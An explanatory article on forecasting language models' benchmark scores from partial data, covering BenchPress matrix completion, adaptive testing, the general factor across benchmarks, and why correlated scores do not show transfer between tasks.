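### Filling in a new model's missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks. Developers test each model on only some benchmarks, so just 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23.3%) were available. Their method, BenchPress, estimates the rest by matrix completion, a technique also used in recommendation systems to predict how someone would rate a film they haven't seen.

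A small made-up table shows the idea:

| | Science | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 85 | 75 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Model C | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| New model | 70 | 60 | ? |

For models A, B and C, the coding score is always twice the science score minus the maths score. If the new model follows the same pattern, it will score 2 × 70 − 60 = 80 in coding. If we used only the average of the science and maths scores, we would expect a lower coding score, between 70 and 75, because the new model's average of 65 is between B's 55 and A's 82.5.

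Two numbers per model, general strength and a lean towards coding or maths, are enough to describe the whole table. Model B has a strength of 60 and leans 10 points towards coding, so it scores 60 in science, 50 in maths and 70 in coding. Such a table has rank 2.

The pattern depends on the other models' coding scores. Without coding scores for A, B or C, the new model's science and maths scores would be compatible with any coding score.

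BenchPress does the same thing with a much larger and messier table:

1. It converts each percentage s to log(s ÷ (100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6.
2. It rescales each benchmark so that they all have the same average and spread.
3. It finds two numbers for each model (f₁ and f₂) and two for each benchmark (w₁ and w₂) that best fit the known scores. It does this by adjusting the models' numbers while the benchmarks' stay fixed, then the reverse, over and over.
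4. It predicts each missing score with the formula below and converts the result back to a percentage.

predicted score = overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂

The offsets allow for models that are generally strong or weak and for benchmarks that are generally easy or hard.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them with BenchPress, the median error was 4.6 points, though some errors were much larger. That median is about as good as anyone could expect from these data, because testing the same model with different software can shift its score by more than 5 points. BenchPress also correctly identified which of two models was better on a benchmark for 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart, and for 83.8% of all pairs without a tie.

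These predictions concern new models on established benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models, so the method could always learn from other models' results on the target benchmark.

In a stricter test, BenchPress predicted the scores of 27 models using data only from models released earlier and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one of the new model's scores, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These medians understate the error somewhat because they count the scores BenchPress was given as errors of zero. If a model has 30 known scores and BenchPress is given ten, the median of all 30 errors is only about the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 actual predictions. With five given scores, it is about the 40th percentile, so the 4.83 is less misleading than the 2.57.

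A new model's accuracy on other tasks may be predictable from fewer questions than one full benchmark contains. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. In each trial, they treated ten of the models as new and used each one's answers to a small number of questions from one set of tasks to predict its accuracy on 112 other tasks. The predictions were off by an average of less than 7 percentage points after 16 questions and less than 6 after 128.

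The method extends the formula from educational testing that Kordi and colleagues used to estimate difficulty. It gives each model several abilities instead of one, and it chooses each question based on the model's previous answers. Questions are most informative when their outcome is uncertain. If a model has a probability p of answering correctly, the information from its answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.09 when p is 90%. The method also favours questions that depend on abilities the target tasks need. When Krumdick and colleagues made it favour questions that use fewer tokens as well, the number of tokens a new model had to read and write to reach a 7-point error fell from 141,000 to 22,000.

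The 112 tasks that the researchers call held out were held out only for the ten new models. The other 55 models had answered every question in them, so the method already had a measure of each question's difficulty. The tasks come from only 27 benchmarks, and the researchers divided them at random, so a held-out set of health questions could come from the same benchmark as law questions the new model had answered. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, and most of the tasks are short and have clear answers. A small trial with one reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no significant loss of accuracy, but it provides little evidence about long projects that involve planning and software tools.

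### The general factor in model scores

A few scores can reveal a lot about a model because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed a similar pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed a general factor to explain it. In the BenchPress data, all 133 benchmarks have a positive weight on the leading factor, and ranking the models by this factor gives a similar order to ranking them by their average scores (a correlation of 0.89). The second factor separates benchmarks on coding and long documents from those on web search and competition maths, and has little to do with overall strength.

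Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation between models on benchmarks the models share. This figure comes from small blocks of the score table with no missing scores, ranging from 42 models on 4 benchmarks to 6 models on 13. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two factors would explain at least 40% of the variation in that block whatever the scores were. Better evidence is that BenchPress's predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two factors and got worse when more were added.

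If one or two numbers account for most of the differences between models, buyers may wonder whether specialised benchmarks are worth checking. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied this question for four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or require a model to complete several steps with software tools. Zhu used a July 2026 leaderboard with scores for 96 model configurations on these four benchmarks and eight others. Some configurations are the same model with different settings.

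Zhu first looked for a factor that the economic benchmarks share and the others lack. If the twelve benchmarks had nothing in common, each factor would account for about one benchmark's worth of variation. The leading factor accounted for 9.53 benchmarks' worth, and the second for 0.91. In random data of the same size, the second factor can reach 1.57 by chance, so Zhu kept only the leading factor, following a rule chosen in advance. Zhu then removed each benchmark's trend over time, and the same rule again left one factor. On this test, the economic benchmarks have no factor of their own.

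Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. The simplest prediction used a model's average score on those eleven, and another used three factors. With ridge regression, a linear method, the average explained 77.1% of the variation in economic scores and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using the factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. So the other benchmarks contain some information about economic performance that a single average loses.

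However, the improvement depends on the prediction method. With two methods built from decision trees, which sort models into groups by thresholds, using three factors instead of the average increased the squared error by 0.18 and 0.23. The linear result is probably the better guide, because the tree methods made larger errors even with the average, and 96 cases are few for such methods. Still, the advantage of three factors is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. With the linear method, the improvement was slightly larger for the eight other benchmarks, averaging 0.048, so the extra factors don't seem to capture anything specific to economic work.

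Zhu also tested predictions for new models on established benchmarks. Zhu derived the factors without using the hidden benchmark, but fitted each regression to about four fifths of the models' scores on that benchmark before predicting the rest.

The two results use different standards, which helps explain why they differ. The structural rule keeps a new factor only if it explains a lot of shared variation, while even a small improvement in prediction can be statistically clear. For a buyer, an overall average is a good summary, and separate scores add a little information.

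### Familiar models on different tasks

A company can rank models for a new task without testing them on it, by assuming that the models that do best on an old benchmark will also do best on the new task. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this assumption with 23 open models from six families, using four popular benchmarks of common sense and eight new tasks. In WinoGrande, one of the benchmarks, a model has to work out what an ambiguous word refers to. The new tasks also require knowledge that the text leaves unstated. They include recognising sarcasm, understanding an indirect request and keeping track of what a character wrongly believes.

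The results varied widely by task. Models that did well on the commonsense benchmarks also tended to do well on the false-belief task and on TRIP, which tests whether a model can judge if a sequence of physical events makes sense. Scores on one of these benchmarks, WinoGrande, had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on the false-belief task. There was also some sign of a link with scores on the sarcasm task. For the other five tasks, no positive correlation was statistically reliable, and for implicature (what a speaker suggests without saying it) some correlations were reliably negative.

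Among 23 models, a model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on a new task by six places on average. Unrelated rankings would differ by about 7.7 places on average, so the benchmarks predicted rank only a little better than chance by this measure. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically had about one model in common, so the benchmarks were also a poor guide to the best models.

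Noise probably explains some of the weak results. After removing ambiguous examples, Gevers and Daelemans had 31 questions for one task and about 60 for two others. With 31 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 50% will often score 9 points too high or too low by chance, which is enough to change how models rank. But noise can't easily explain correlations that are reliably negative.

The researchers also used regressions to predict each model family's accuracy on a task from the results of the other five families. The predictors were model size, scores on three general tests and scores on the commonsense benchmarks. This method predicts how new models will do on a known task, because it needs the other families' scores on that task. Adding the commonsense scores helped most with the false-belief task and TRIP, where the best regressions explained 48% and 45% of the variation in accuracy.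 For sarcasm and a test of emotional inference, every regression did worse than guessing the average.

Improving the benchmarks' questions didn't make them better predictors of performance on other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans tested a cleaned-up or reworded version of each benchmark, and most versions gave nearly the same ranking of models as the original. The exception was a reworded WinoGrande, whose correlation with the false-belief task was only 0.35.

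This seems to conflict with the strong general factor in the BenchPress data, but the two studies cover different ranges of ability and different kinds of tasks. The 84 models in BenchPress range from one with a billion parameters to the leading commercial systems of early 2026, and differences that large show up on almost any test. Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 open models from older families such as Llama 3 and OPT. Their tasks also depend on subtle points of conversation, whereas many of the BenchPress benchmarks cover science, maths and coding. For a hospital choosing among three models of similar strength, published scores will probably be less helpful than the general factor suggests.

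### A task that nobody has scored

The hospital with the discharge letters has no scores from other models on its task. The general factor still gives it some reason to expect that a stronger model will write better summaries, because almost every benchmark so far has followed that pattern. But the hospital can't predict whether the best model will get 95% of the letters right or 40%, because it doesn't know the benchmark's offset or its weights on the two factors in BenchPress's formula.

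To use BenchPress, the hospital would first have to score other models on its letters, so it might as well score the model it wants. If doctors check 100 of that model's summaries, the hospital will know the model's success rate to within about 10 percentage points. Matrix completion, the method behind BenchPress, saves money when other people have already published scores for the target task, or when a developer needs to run the same tests on dozens of models.

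Another approach starts from a description of the task. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, divide mathematics into 35 abilities, such as algebra and solving problems in several steps. A language model labelled each question with the abilities it needs, and experts checked a sample of the labels. The researchers then estimated 41 models' level in each ability from their answers. For every ability a question needs, they calculate

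(model's ability − question's difficulty) × discrimination

where discrimination measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a question needs algebra and multi-step reasoning. The model's abilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difficulties are 0.5 and 0.7, and the discrimination is 0.5. The results are +0.15 for algebra and −0.05 for multi-step reasoning, and a small neural network converts them into a probability of a correct answer.

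Zhang and colleagues tested the predictions on questions from the same benchmark and from a different one. Across benchmarks, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They found that the general approach also worked in physics, chemistry and computer science.

This is closer to what the hospital needs, since anyone can label the abilities in a new task by reading it. But the formula also requires each question's difficulty and discrimination, which the method estimates from models' answers. For a question that no model has tried, those numbers would have to come from another source. Moving from one maths test to another is also a much smaller step than moving from maths to discharge letters.

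Language models might be able to make such forecasts directly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention earlier work in which language models predicted scores from written descriptions alone. They also gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models on the target benchmark and asked it to predict the missing score. Its median error was 4.70 points when they hid the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.50 when they showed them. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 had learned something useful about the benchmarks, or because it had memorized published scores, which would not help with a task that has no published scores.

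### Why scores that rise together do not show transfer

Transfer happens within one model, while a correlation between benchmarks is measured across different models. Scores on two tasks can therefore correlate strongly even when learning one task does not help a model with the other.

Suppose a developer releases a model each year and trains it on more maths and more law each time. Maths training has no effect on law, and law training has no effect on maths:

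| Model | Units of maths training | Units of law training | Maths score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 30 |
| 2025 | 2 | 2 | 55 | 50 |
| 2026 | 3 | 3 | 70 | 70 |

The two scores have a correlation of exactly 1, so the maths score predicts the law score perfectly. The developer then gives the 2024 model two more units of maths training. Its maths score rises to 70 and its law score stays at 30, but a forecast based on the table would put the law score at 70 too.

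It would also be a mistake to conclude from a lack of correlation that no transfer occurred. If every developer trained on the same maths problems, and this raised every model's law score by ten points, the transfer would be real. But it wouldn't produce any correlation, because the models wouldn't differ in how much maths training they had received.

Real models differ in size, training data and release date, and all three can make scores rise together. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor (R² = 0.505). Predictions that used release date, size and similar facts but no test scores explained 46% of the variation in the economic benchmarks. Zhu also cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. The effect of training data is harder to study because developers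 rarely publish what they train on, but a company that pays for more maths problems probably pays for more code and science too.

Removing these influences statistically would not isolate transfer. Even after adjusting for date, two models from the same month can differ in size and data, and release date partly reflects real improvements in training methods. When Zhu subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, the leading factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the change that runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for size, model family and general test scores together, none of their correlations remained statistically reliable, though with 23 models they could easily have missed a moderate one.

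Some evidence also suggests that much of the correlation isn't due to learning that carries over between similar tasks. If it were, benchmarks on the same subject might be especially useful for prediction. But when Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid every other benchmark in the target's category, BenchPress's errors didn't change detectably. Gevers and Daelemans likewise found that social benchmarks were not consistently better at predicting social tasks, or physical benchmarks at predicting physical ones. This evidence is weak because the categories are rough and learning might carry over between tasks that look different.

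An experiment could measure transfer directly:

1. Make several copies of one pre-trained model.
2. Train half of the copies on the source task, such as maths.
3. Train the other half for just as long on material that has nothing to do with the source or the target.
4. Test all the copies on the target task, such as law, and compare the two groups.
5. Repeat the experiment with other random seeds and other starting models.

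Huan and colleagues' study of mathematics training compared copies of one model that were trained in different ways. The copies had the same size, release date and pre-training, so none of these could explain differences in their results. The copy trained to imitate long solutions got better at maths but much worse at non-reasoning tests. This would be hard to predict from a leaderboard, where models with higher maths scores tend to do better at nearly everything.

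Researchers could then run this experiment on many pairs of tasks and check whether the pairs whose scores correlate most across public models also show the most transfer. If they do, published scores would be a quick guide to which training data will help with which task. If they don't, the scores are useful only for deciding which tests to run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, Zhu, and Gevers and Daelemans all used scores from existing models, so their results can't show whether correlation predicts transfer.

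### When a forecast is enough

A forecast can be useful without a causal explanation. A buyer who wants to predict a new model's score on a programming benchmark doesn't need to know why programming scores correlate with science scores. The buyer only needs the correlation to hold for that model, and it roughly did for most models in the BenchPress data. Finding the cause would take many expensive training runs and might not improve the forecast.

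This is right as long as the new model was built in much the same way as the earlier ones. BenchPress was more accurate for models that closely resembled one already in the table. It was also more accurate for new models when the table included fairly recent ones rather than only the oldest third. A model built by an unusual method might not resemble any in the table, so its forecast could be badly wrong.

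Forecasts are least reliable when someone trains a model specifically to raise the scores used to make them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a set of five benchmarks from which BenchPress could predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points, again counting the known scores as errors of zero. The set includes GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and the programming contest site Codeforces. If developers knew that buyers looked only at these five, they could train heavily on similar questions. This would raise the five scores and the forecasts for the other 128 benchmarks, whether or not the model had improved on them.

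Developers could make the same mistake unintentionally. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that companies repeatedly run the same benchmarks during development to compare versions of a model, and suggest that prediction could replace some of these runs. But those versions often differ in their training data. If one version had extra maths training and scored higher on maths, BenchPress would predict higher scores on other tasks too, because its predictions are based on released models that improved at many things at once. The developer would have to run the other tests to find out whether the extra training had helped, done nothing or caused forgetting.

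BenchPress estimates how far to trust each prediction, based on how much several prediction methods disagree and how many related scores are available. For the most trusted fifth of the predictions, the median error was 1.83 points. These estimates could help a developer decide which benchmarks to skip for an ordinary new model. But they are based on errors for released models, so they might miss unreliable predictions for a model whose developer trained it specifically to do well on the five chosen benchmarks.
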